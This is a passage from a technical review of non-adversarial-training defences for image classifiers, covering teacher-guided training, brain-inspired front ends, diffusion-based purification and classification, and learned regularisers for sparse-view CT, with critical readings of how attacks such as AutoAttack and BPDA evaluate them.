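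| Robust Tiny-ImageNet network with a new last layer | 77.2 | 28.0 | 24.9 | 22.5 |
| IGAM, Tiny-ImageNet teacher, fixed enlargement | 88.7 | 47.6 | 45.1 | 43.0 |
| IGAM, Tiny-ImageNet teacher, learned enlargement | 93.2 | 44.5 | 32.4 | 18.7 |
| IGAM, MNIST teacher | 93.6 | 56.9 | 43.5 | – |
| Adversarial, seven PGD steps | 87.3 | 47.3 | 45.9 | 45.3 |

With fixed enlargement, the student comes within 2.3 points of adversarial training under the longest attack. Its accuracy barely changes after 20 attack steps, so the result is more credible than JARN's. The student is nearly twice as robust as a Tiny-ImageNet network with only its last layer retrained. Chan and colleagues suggest that frozen weights keep such a network from learning features suited to the new task, whereas all the student's weights can change.

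The MNIST result is much less convincing. A robust digit network with a new last layer classified only 33.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so it seems to have learned little that helps with CIFAR-10. The student's accuracy fell by 13 points when the attack went from 10 to 20 steps, and there are no results for longer attacks. The student with learned enlargement lost 12 points over the same increase in steps and another 14 by 100 steps.

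On CIFAR-100, with a CIFAR-10 teacher, the student reached 21.7% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 23.5% for adversarial training. Removing the discriminator lowered the student's accuracy to 3.9%, while removing the direct comparison of gradients lowered it to 16.0%. Training the student took 347 seconds per epoch, compared with 815 for adversarial training, but this excludes the time spent adversarially training the teacher.

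"Without adversarial examples" can mean that the classifier trains only on natural images, or that no stage of the method uses attacks. IGAM meets the first condition but not the second, because its teacher was adversarially trained. The robustified dataset also fails the second, because it was built using an adversarially trained model. It meets the first only loosely, because its images are no longer natural, though they aren't designed to fool the new classifier.

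### A fixed model of the visual cortex

Monkeys and people recognise objects under perturbations that fool ordinary networks, without any adversarial training. A prior taken from a brain could therefore pass the attack-free test.

Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, began with the observation that networks with a layer resembling the primary visual cortex of primates (V1) were more robust to attacks. V1 is the first area of the cortex to process visual signals. They built a model of it, the VOneBlock, and placed it in front of ordinary convolutional networks. Training changes the network behind the block but never the block's filters, which have three parts:

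- Gabor filters, which are small striped patterns that fade out at the edges, respond to bars of a particular orientation and width. Measurements of real neurons constrain their range.
- Two kinds of nonlinear function imitate V1's simple cells, which react to a bar at an exact position, and its complex cells, which tolerate small shifts.
- A noise generator makes the responses vary at random, as those of neurons do.

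The noise follows a Poisson model, in which the variance equals the average response. A unit with an average response of 4 has a standard deviation of 2, so an attack that raises this average to 5 shifts it by half a standard deviation. The network behind the block cannot reliably detect such a change in one unit, but small changes shared by many units can still mislead it.

Dapello and colleagues trained these networks, which they call VOneNets, on ImageNet. They report an 18% improvement over the original networks and 3% over the best earlier methods. The benchmark combines attacks that use the network's gradients with ordinary corruptions such as blur, so these figures do not measure accuracy under attack alone.

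*Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023) tested the VOneBlock in front of a small network, using AutoAttack at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 and taking extra care with the block's randomness. Without the block, the network had zero robust accuracy. Adding it gave a small but real gain in robustness, far smaller than the gain from adversarial training, and none of the block's components had a meaningful effect alone. The paper also replaced the V1 model with a scattering network, a fixed bank of generic wavelet filters. Noise was again essential, and simple Gaussian noise worked better than the imitation of neuronal noise. The gain therefore does not seem to depend on copying biology closely.

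Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, could not get AutoAttack to run on any of seven VOneNets. They attribute this to altered or masked gradients and suspect that earlier evaluations overestimated the networks' robustness. But an attack that fails to run is weak evidence for or against robustness, and the 2023 test did find some. The noise may help more through its effect on training than by confusing the attacker. According to a 2024 survey, *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models*, using the noise only in training helped more than using it only at test time.

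*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) examines how the noise helps. The noise turns the response to a single image into a cloud of possible responses, and if the clouds for a clean and a perturbed image overlap, the rest of the network cannot easily tell the two images apart. Robustness gained this way trades off against clean accuracy, presumably because more noise also makes different objects harder to distinguish. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) adds the processing before V1, but aims for robustness to ordinary corruptions instead of attacks.

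### Training towards recorded neural responses

In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) used neural recordings instead of a hand-designed model of V1. They showed mice 5,100 greyscale ImageNet pictures and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time. Single responses were very noisy, so they trained a small network to predict the responses and used its predictions instead.

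Let $r_i$ be the list of predicted responses to picture $i$ and $\bar r$ its average over all pictures. The similarity of two pictures is the cosine

$$S_{ij}^{\text{neural}}=\frac{(r_i-\bar r)\cdot(r_j-\bar r)}{\|r_i-\bar r\|_2\,\|r_j-\bar r\|_2}.$$

Li and colleagues calculated the same quantity from the classifier's internal features and penalised the difference:

$$L_{\text{sim}}=\Big(\operatorname{arctanh}S_{ij}^{\text{CNN}}-\operatorname{arctanh}S_{ij}^{\text{neural}}\Big)^2 .$$

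The arctanh function magnifies differences between values near 1 or between values near −1, so the difference between 0.8 and 0.9 adds about 14 times as much to the loss as the difference between 0 and 0.1. The classifier, a ResNet-18, trained alternately on labelled greyscale CIFAR-10 images and on pairs of the pictures that the mice had seen, without any adversarial examples.

Under the strongest random noise, the penalty raised accuracy from about 20% to about 50%. For adversarial attacks, Li and colleagues measured the smallest change that fooled the network on each of 1,000 images and took the median, so half of the images have an adversarial example within that distance.

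| Target of the penalty | Median $\ell_\infty$ change | Median $\ell_2$ change |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Features of an ordinary VGG19 network | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Neural similarities, shuffled | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Neural similarities | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The median of 0.0034 is only 0.87/255, so the network would probably have almost no robust accuracy at the usual limit of 8/255. Li and colleagues give a figure of 0.029, or about 7.4/255, for the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues. Li and colleagues argue that their penalty does not specialise in one norm, whereas adversarial training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks can do badly against attacks in other norms.

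The shuffled control, which assigns the similarities to the wrong pictures, still gives about half of the gain in both norms. The information in the mouse recordings therefore raises the $\ell_\infty$ median by only about 0.1/255.

Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, found that the target similarities may not need to come from neural data. The similarities from the V1 model correlated strongly ($r=0.83$) with the cosine similarity of the raw pixels, so they kept the loss but computed the target from the pixels. The target is 1 if the pixel similarity is above a threshold, usually 0.8, −1 if it is below minus the threshold, and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.8, the loss encourages matching features for two images with a pixel similarity of 0.85 and unrelated features for two with a similarity of 0.6.

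This rule worked as well as the neural penalty against random noise, transferred FGSM examples and the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels. Raw pixel similarities without the threshold helped against noise and the Boundary Attack but not against transferred examples. Neither the rule nor the neural penalty protected against SimBA, an attack that tries small changes one at a time and keeps those that lower the network's confidence. Attias and colleagues did not test attacks that use the network's gradients, and they do not claim to match adversarial training.

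The rule is hand-designed, because the target for each pair of pictures depends only on those two pictures. In these tests, it does as well as a prior estimated from recordings of thousands of neurons. Like networks trained on neural data, networks trained with the rule rely more on coarse patterns than on fine detail. However, Shao, Ren and colleagues point to evidence that people rely on a narrow band of spatial frequencies rather than simply favouring the lowest ones, so a preference for coarse patterns may not be what makes human vision robust.

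Other groups have used monkeys, whose vision is closer to ours. *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021) trains one network both to classify images and to predict the responses of V1 neurons, and reports greater robustness. Li and colleagues had argued that predicting responses is a looser constraint than matching similarities, because the final prediction layer can compensate for differences in the underlying features.

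In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) trained a network to match recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that represents whole objects. They report that this improved both the network's agreement with human behaviour and its adversarial robustness. The result suggests that late visual areas also contain useful information, but it does not establish that neural data can replace adversarial training at the usual perturbation limits.

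### Are brain-like networks more robust?

The case for copying neurons depends on neurons being more robust than the units of artificial networks. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) tested this by searching for small image changes that disturb individual recording sites in monkey IT. It concluded that adversarially trained networks may already be as robust as these neurons. The monkey's perception could still be more robust than its single neurons, since it draws on many of them. A penalty that copies neurons one by one might miss whatever the brain gains by combining them.

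Hoak and colleagues compared 106 measures from Brain-Score with adversarial robustness across 118 ImageNet networks. Brain-Score is a library that compares networks with neural recordings and human behaviour, and also tests them on tasks such as recognising distorted images. The researchers measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at $\ell_\infty$ limits of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. Average similarity to neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy (a correlation of about 0.36). Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1%, and the relationship was significant only at the smallest limit. Average performance on the other tasks explained up to 27%.

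Some individual measures predicted robustness much better. The six with the strongest positive correlations all relate to texture. Some compare a network with neural responses to textures in visual areas V1 and V2, and others measure how often it classifies an object by shape when shape and texture conflict. With 106 measures, a few would stand out by chance, so this finding needs a test on new networks. Hoak and colleagues also set the perturbation limits to at most a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet, because stronger attacks would have left most of the networks with near-zero accuracy.

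A correlation across existing networks cannot show what happens when someone deliberately makes a network more brain-like. The reverse experiment, which makes networks robust and tests whether they become more brain-like, has a clearer result. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compares networks with recordings from monkey IT and V4, an intermediate visual area, by measuring how closely their evidence for each classification agrees. Nine adversarially trained ImageNet networks from RobustBench were no closer to the monkeys than ordinary networks were, even though their representations differed greatly from those of ordinary networks.

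## Using a generative model as the classifier

Most of the learned priors described so far affect only training, which produces an ordinary classifier. A generative model, which learns what images look like, can instead be used in every prediction. It can clean an image before an ordinary classifier labels it, or it can serve as the classifier.

### How much of image space a network assigns to a class

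An ordinary classifier learns to tell its classes apart but is never trained on inputs that belong to no class. As a result, it can confidently assign a class to an image that a person would not recognise as that class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) show this in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 90%. To sample from it, they start with random noise and change the pixels by gradient ascent until the probability passes 90%. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting "cat" still looks like noise to a person.

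Their main measure of the set's size is the participation ratio,

$$d_{\text{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along their $j$th principal direction. Variances of 1, 1 and 0 give a dimension of 2, while 9, 1 and 0 give only 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies in one direction. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 the ratio is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of one class it is about 10.

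A second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a one-dimensional curve the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first, but in 20 dimensions it is only about 3.5% further. This method gives about 20 dimensions for photographs and at least 500 for the network, which is only a lower bound because the number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with the dimension. On ImageNet, the participation ratio of an ordinary ResNet-50 exceeds 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

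Salvatore and colleagues propose this as the origin of adversarial examples. A set that extends in almost every direction passes close to any image, including images of other classes. They support the idea with a toy model, in which the set is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid at a random position in a $D$-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

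$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\sqrt{d/6}-R\Big\}^2 ,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds one sixth. With 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a thin ellipsoid to about 50 for a full one. An attack with a limit of 8/255 covers a squared distance of at most 3, so the toy model reproduces the direction of the effect but not how close real adversarial examples are.

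The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks have smaller perceptual manifolds. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and found a clear negative correlation between manifold dimension and robust accuracy. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250. For one network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the samples for the lowest-dimensional classes were recognisable as a deer, a dog and a horse, with participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140.

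The correlation does not prove that a lower dimension makes a network robust. Adversarial training could produce both, since it makes a network's output change slowly, so gradient ascent must alter a noise image much more to reach 90% confidence. The 90% threshold also selects a more extreme set of images in a robust network, because robust networks give only 60–70% confidence to the test images they classify correctly, while ordinary ones often give 95% or more.

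The sampling method may contribute too. Random noise varies almost equally in all 3,072 directions, so if a tiny change is enough to pass the threshold, the sample remains nearly pure noise and the participation ratio is close to 3,072. Dimension and distance from noise are then partly the same measurement. Salvatore and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would train a network to have a smaller perceptual manifold, without adversarial examples, and check whether its robust accuracy rises.

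Their result is still a reason to try generative models, which learn where real images lie and should give noise a low probability.

### Cleaning the image first

Diffusion purification keeps the ordinary classifier and places a diffusion model in front of it. Neither network needs adversarial examples in training. The defence adds Gaussian noise to the input image, which masks the much smaller adversarial perturbation, and the diffusion model then removes the noise. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, but too much erases the object, and the diffusion model may then reconstruct a cat as a dog.

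Nie and colleagues introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, in 2022 and reported robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. An attacker who knows the defence must differentiate through the entire chain of denoising steps, and storing the intermediate results takes more memory than a graphics card has. Nie and colleagues therefore approximated the gradient. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned whether the usual attacks suited such defences, and *ADBM* (2024) also judged the existing tests of DiffPure insufficient.

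Later evaluators mostly used gradient checkpointing, which stores only the image after each denoising step and recalculates everything else when working backwards through the chain. This takes longer but gives exact gradients. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) and *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) both used it. *DiffAttack* (2023) instead changed the loss that the attack maximises. The table gives DiffPure's percentage accuracy under each evaluation, with two sizes of classifier behind the diffusion model.

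| Evaluation | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, approximate gradients | 70.64 | 71.29 |
| *DiffAttack* | 46.88 | 45.31 |
| Chen and colleagues, exact gradients | – | 44.53 |
| Du and colleagues, exact gradients | 42.75 | – |

The stronger evaluations agree fairly well, but each is sensitive to how it handles the defence's randomness. Every purification draws new noise, so the classifier may get the same image right once and wrong the next time. Du and colleagues warn that an evaluator who stops at the first wrong answer overestimates the attack. When they re-ran DiffAttack and averaged the predictions over 50 purifications, the defence kept 61.57% accuracy instead of 46.88%. Their own figure of 42.75% uses the same averaging, so it is more reliable, although it comes from only 510 images. It puts DiffPure slightly below the 2018 network of Madry and colleagues.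 On 100 ImageNet images at 4/255, they measured 22% with a ResNet-50 classifier, for which Nie and colleagues had reported 40.93%.

Purification with an energy-based model fared much worse. Such a model assigns low energy, a numerical score, to likely images, and the defence moves the input towards lower energy in 1,500 small random steps. Earlier evaluators attacked it with BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which here calculates the gradient as if the cleaning process left the image unchanged. For a version of the model with a smooth activation function, Du and colleagues found an accuracy of 49.80% under BPDA and 6.08% with exact gradients.

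### Classification by Bayes' rule

Chen and colleagues examined successful attacks on DiffPure and found that part of the perturbation remained after the diffusion model cleaned the image. The remaining perturbation caused the ordinary classifier to mislabel the image, even though the diffusion model had not turned it into an image of another class. They therefore removed that classifier and used the diffusion model to classify images.

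If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y|x)=\frac{p(x|y)}{\sum_{y'}p(x|y')} .$$

A diffusion model cannot easily compute the probability density $p(x|y)$, but its denoising error provides a lower bound on the logarithm:

$$\log p(x|y)\;\ge\;-e_y+C,\qquad e_y=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\Big[w_t\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\epsilon\big\|_2^2\Big].$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise added to the image, $x_t$ is the noisy image at noise level $t$, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise when it receives the label $y$, $w_t$ is a weight, and $C$ is a constant small enough to ignore. Chen and colleagues treat the bound as if it were exact, so the probability of class $y$ is proportional to $\exp(-e_y)$. To classify an image, the program does the following:

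1. It adds known noise to the image at many different levels.
2. It runs the diffusion model on each noisy image once for every class label and measures the error.
3. It averages the errors for each label and picks the label with the smallest average.

If the average error is 3.1 with the label "cat" and 5.1 with the label "dog", and there are no other classes, the probabilities are 88% and 12%.

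The rule only compares classes. If an image of pure noise has a log density of −5,000 as a cat and −5,010 as a dog, it is extremely improbable under both classes, yet the classifier labels it a cat with over 99.99% confidence. Using a generative model therefore does not by itself shrink the perceptual manifolds that Salvatore and colleagues measured.

Chen and colleagues found that a classifier built from an optimal diffusion model had 100% robust accuracy, and argue that better diffusion models would solve the problem. However, their optimal model has the lowest possible error on both the training and the test images, so it has in effect memorised every test image with its label. A slightly perturbed test image is still closest to its own original, so the classifier labels it correctly. The result therefore does not show how an optimal model would classify new images.

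The table gives percentage accuracies on 512 CIFAR-10 images for the trained model and several alternatives, at an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation limit of 8/255 and an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5. The training data for both adversarially trained networks also included images from a diffusion model.

| Method | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBGC | 95.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| HybViT | 95.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
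| JEM | 92.90 | 8.20 | 26.37 |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55 | 35.94 | 76.95 |
| Likelihood maximisation, ordinary classifier | 87.89 | 71.68 | 75.00 |
| Likelihood maximisation, diffusion classifier | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_\infty$ | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_2$ | 95.90 | 53.32 | 84.77 |

The first three rows are earlier classifiers that also model the data. HybViT's failure is unsurprising, because it learns the density of images with a diffusion model but still predicts the class with a standard classifier. JEM uses an energy-based model of images and labels together. SBGC is the most informative of the three because it applies Bayes' rule to densities from a score-based model, much as the diffusion classifier does, and still has no robust accuracy. A model of the data is therefore not enough to make a classifier robust. The diffusion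 classifier may do better because it averages errors over many noise levels, which is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that using fewer levels hardly changed clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy considerably.

The diffusion classifier's robust accuracy of 35.94% is fairly credible because AutoAttack can use its gradients directly, and they vary little between random draws. This accuracy is slightly below the 39.60% that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained with a plain gradient penalty on a small network. Under the $\ell_2$ attack, the diffusion classifier does better than the network adversarially trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes but worse than the one trained against $\ell_2$ changes.

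The main result, 75.67%, requires an additional step called likelihood maximisation. Before classifying an image, the program changes each pixel by up to 8/255 over five steps to make the image more probable under the diffusion model when the model is given no class label. This is another form of purification. Most of the extra robustness comes from this step, since using it with an ordinary classifier already reaches 71.68%.

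Chen and colleagues evaluated this step mainly with BPDA, the approximation that failed badly against energy-based purification. They had enough memory to calculate exact gradients only for a single-step version, which kept 69.53% accuracy, compared with 69.92% under BPDA. The close agreement is reassuring, and five steps are far fewer than 1,500, but the approximation could still get worse between one step and five. With 512 images, the figure also has a standard error of about two points. The lead over adversarial training is therefore less certain than the robustness of the plain diffusion classifier.

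StAdv is another attack, which slightly warps the image instead of changing pixel values independently. The plain diffusion classifier kept its full clean accuracy of 93.55% against it, while the adversarially trained networks fell to about 5% or less. An attack that doesn't lower accuracy at all may not be working, so this result needs a test with a stronger attack. A follow-up, *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024), looks for robustness guarantees for the diffusion classifier that would not depend on the strength of any attack.

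### Small classifiers on frozen diffusion features

In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes use much less of the diffusion model. They add a fixed amount of noise to the image, pass it once through a frozen diffusion model trained without labels, and take the activations of one block as features. They train only the head, a single linear or attention layer that predicts the class from these features.

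Their CIFAR-10 results contain several warning signs. The table shows percentage accuracies for three of the classifiers. A higher noise step means more noise.

| Head | Noise step | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 81.00 | 81.27 | 60.64 | 59.55 | 4.00 |
| Attention | 50 | 81.00 | 80.96 | 34.05 | 33.40 | 46.00 |
| Attention | 90 | 73.00 | 73.79 | 39.43 | 44.38 | 56.00 |

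The linear head appears robust under PGD but has almost no accuracy left under AutoAttack. As with DeepDefense, the attention heads are more accurate under AutoAttack than under one of its components, in this case APGD. This could be because the classifier draws fresh noise for each prediction, so an adversarial example that works with one draw may fail with the next. The ten-step PGD attack hardly changes any of the three accuracies. For ImageNet classification, the paper reports only an attack of the same name, which reduced a linear head's accuracy from 61.9% to 46.3%.

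When Huang and colleagues averaged the attack over the random draws, the attention head's accuracy at noise step 50 fell from 46.0% to 17.3%.

### The cost of each prediction

An ordinary classifier, including an adversarially trained one, needs one pass through one network per prediction. A frozen-feature classifier is nearly as simple, but the other two methods run a diffusion model many times. In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) timed purification methods for ImageNet on one H100 graphics card. DiffPure took 4.13 seconds per image, and a later method that purifies each image eight times took 46.98 seconds. Their method took 1.08 seconds because it uses a diffusion model that needs only 29 steps. Classifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images once would take 15 hours with the fastest method and 27 days with the slowest.

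Nguyen and colleagues also report 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 4/255, and call it a record for both purification and adversarial training. The claim is wrong for adversarial training, since several adversarially trained networks exceed 50% at the same limit.

The diffusion classifier runs the diffusion model once for each class at each noise level, so a thousand classes need a hundred times as many runs as ten. Chen and colleagues changed the model's last layer to estimate the noise for all classes at once, which reduces this to one run per noise level, but they had to train the modified model.

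The computation required also makes the robustness claims harder to check. An attack with 100 steps and 20 random draws per step must differentiate through 2,000 purifications for every image. Evaluators therefore use a few hundred images instead of the 10,000 in a standard CIFAR-10 test, and they have a strong incentive to use the approximate gradients that made DiffPure look so robust.

### Diffusion features as a target for adversarial training

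Huang and colleagues avoid the cost at test time by using the diffusion model only in training. Their method adds a term to the adversarial training loss:

$$L_{\text{AT}}-\lambda\,\cos\!\big(P(h(\hat x)),\,h^{\text{diff}}(x_t,t,y)\big).$$

The classifier takes the adversarial example $\hat x$ and computes features $h(\hat x)$. The frozen diffusion model takes the original image with a little random noise added, $x_t$, together with its label $y$, and computes features $h^{\text{diff}}$. A small trainable network $P$ maps between the two sets of features, and training increases their cosine similarity, so the classifier learns to represent an attacked image much as the diffusion model represents the original. After training, Huang and colleagues discard both $P$ and the diffusion model.

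The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack in percent, with perturbations limited to 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet. ViT networks are vision transformers, and ConvNeXt-B is a convolutional network.

| Dataset and network | Synthetic images | Clean | Clean, with alignment | Robust | Robust, with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.62 | 89.18 | 55.27 | 57.71 |
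| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35 | 95.13 | 71.31 | 72.03 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/2 | 1 million | 68.53 | 69.95 | 36.52 | 37.43 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40 | 76.30 | 54.34 | 56.42 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 74.67 | 76.86 | 54.88 | 55.53 |

Alignment improves both clean and robust accuracy in every row, whereas most defences improve robustness but reduce clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the robust gain is smaller when the classifier also trains on synthetic images, which suggests that the features and the images provide some of the same knowledge. The method adds about 4% to the training time on CIFAR and 13% on ImageNet. Longer training can have a similar effect on robustness. With a WideResNet-28-10 and one million synthetic images, alignment raised robust accuracy from 63.35% to 64.09%, while doubling the number of epochs without alignment raised it to 63.96%.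 Alignment had the larger effect on clean accuracy.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the content of the diffusion features matters. They trained a network of the same design as the diffusion model's encoder on equally noisy images, but to predict labels instead of removing noise. With this network's features as the target, robust accuracy was 62.62%, lower than without alignment. Features from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general image generator that they did not retrain on CIFAR-10, gave 63.60%. On ImageNet, they tried features from DINOv3, MAE and CLIP, which were pretrained without a diffusion objective, and training collapsed within a few epochs each time, even with a much smaller $\lambda$. The benefit therefore seems to depend on what a model learns by removing noise from images, though these experiments used the features only alongside adversarial training.

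## Hand-designed and learned regularisers compared in image reconstruction

Researchers who reconstruct images from incomplete measurements have long used hand-designed regularisers, and many now learn regularisers from data, so the two kinds of prior can be compared on the same task. In this field, robustness usually means that reconstructions stay accurate when the images or the measurements change, for example when a scanner uses fewer X-rays. This differs from resistance to an attacker because nobody chooses these changes to be as harmful as possible.

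### Data fit plus a regulariser

In computed tomography (CT), a scanner sends X-rays through a body from many angles and records how much each ray weakens. A program must then work out the image $x$ from the measurements

$$y=Ax+n ,$$

where the matrix $A$ describes the scanner and $n$ is noise. Sparse-view CT uses few angles, which lowers the radiation dose but leaves many images that fit the measurements almost equally well.

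*Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* (Schönlieb and Shumaylov, 2025) gives the classical definition of a well-posed problem: a solution exists, there is only one, and it changes continuously with the data. In practice, small measurement errors can cause large errors in the reconstructed image. Suppose a scanner measures $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1+1.01x_2$ for a two-pixel image $(x_1, x_2)$. The image (1, 1) gives the measurements 2 and 2.01. If noise raises the second measurement to 2.02, the only image that fits exactly is (0, 2).

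The usual remedy is to minimise the data misfit plus a weighted regulariser:

$$\hat x=\arg\min_x\;\tfrac12\|Ax-y\|_2^2+\lambda R(x).$$

This resembles the training objective of a regularised classifier, but the unknown is an image instead of a network's weights, so the regulariser directly describes which images are plausible. It is often a prior in the strict Bayesian sense, in which case the minimiser is the most probable image given the measurements.

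### Total variation

The standard hand-designed choice is total variation (TV), the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. For a single row of pixels,

$$R_{\text{TV}}(x)=\sum_j|x_{j+1}-x_j| .$$

For the two-pixel image, TV is 0 for (1, 1) and 2 for (0, 2). With $\lambda=0.01$, the objective is 0.00005 for (1, 1) and 0.02 for (0, 2), so the regulariser rules out the wild solution (0, 2) in favour of one with a tiny misfit.

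TV is based on the assumption that images consist of flat regions with sharp borders. A row with one sharp edge, (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), has a TV of 1, and so does the gradual ramp (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1). A sum of squared differences would be 1 for the edge but only 0.2 for the ramp, so it would favour blurring. Noise raises TV, so the noisy row (0, 0.1, 0, 1, 0.9, 1) has a TV of 1.4. If these six numbers are direct measurements of the pixels and $\lambda=0.1$, the best reconstruction is 0.067 three times, followed by 0.933 three times.

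The noise has gone and the edge is still sharp, but the step is only 0.87 high. The same $\lambda$ can erase small details, such as a lesion in a medical image. It turns the row (0, 0, 0.2, 0, 0) into a uniform 0.04, because a lone bright pixel adds two jumps to the penalty and removing it worsens the fit only slightly.

### Learning the regulariser

Hertrich, Wong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems* that TV is the simplest member of a larger family of regularisers. It applies two filters, which compute horizontal and vertical differences, and adds up their absolute values. A learned version keeps this structure but replaces the absolute value with another function, and estimates the filters and part of that function from images. More elaborate versions replace the filters with a deep network.

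In bilevel learning, a program reconstructs training images with the current regulariser, compares the results with the true images and adjusts the regulariser to reduce the error. Adversarial regularisation avoids these repeated reconstructions. It trains $R$ to separate good images $x_i$ from poor ones $\tilde x_j$, which come from a crude inversion of noisy measurements:

$$\frac1n\sum_iR(x_i)-\frac1m\sum_jR(\tilde x_j)+\mu\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\|\nabla R(x)\|_2-1\big)^2\Big].$$

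The expectation is taken over random blends of good and poor images, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the last term. Without that term, multiplying $R$ by ten would make the difference between the two averages ten times larger but separate the images no better. The good and poor images need not show the same objects. Under idealised conditions, the distance to the data manifold is an optimal $R$.

The method is called "adversarial" because the GAN loss inspired its own loss. The low-quality images it uses contain only ordinary noise and reconstruction artefacts, so it uses no adversarial examples of the kind designed to fool classifiers.

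Plug-and-play methods use a denoiser in place of an explicit formula for $R$. They repeat the step

$$x_{t+1}=D\big(x_t-\eta A^\top(Ax_t-y)\big).$$

The expression in brackets adjusts the image to fit the measurements better, with step size $\eta$. The network $D$, trained to remove Gaussian noise from images, then denoises the result. If the measurements contain no information about a component of the image, that component comes from the denoiser and the starting image.

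### The 2025 comparison of learned regularisers

Hertrich and colleagues tested many combinations of regulariser and training method on LoDoPaB-CT, a public collection of chest CT images, with 60 angles and Gaussian noise. They measured accuracy by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises by 3 decibels (dB) when the mean squared error halves.

The researchers trained each regulariser either on CT images or only on ordinary photographs. When they used photographs, they adjusted just two numbers on five CT images: the regulariser's weight and a scaling factor. The table shows PSNR on 128 test images for selected methods. The small filter model has about 15,000 parameters and the deep network about 400,000.

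| Regulariser | Training | Learned from photographs | Learned from CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small filter model | Bilevel | 32.17 | 32.30 |
| Small filter model | Adversarial regularisation | 32.14 | 32.23 |
| Deep network | Bilevel | 33.23 | 33.67 |
| Deep network | Adversarial regularisation | 32.43 | 32.33 |
| Plug-and-play denoiser | Denoising | 31.29 | 32.08 |

TV reached 30.99 dB. Every regulariser learned from CT images beat it, and so did 21 of the 24 learned from photographs. The small filter model beat TV by over 1 dB and did almost as well when it was trained only on photographs, perhaps because it learns local patterns that many kinds of image share.

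The deep network gained more, but in a separate denoising test on photographs it produced convincing castle windows that differed from the real ones. Hertrich and colleagues consider such false details much rarer than in networks trained to perform the whole reconstruction. They did not test the effect of errors in the scanner model or non-Gaussian noise.

### The 2026 comparison under changed images

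In *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT*, Abo Oraig (2026) reports a less favourable result for a single plug-and-play denoiser, an eight-layer convolutional network. The first experiments used 28-by-28-pixel images, with simulated scans from 20 angles and moderate Gaussian noise.

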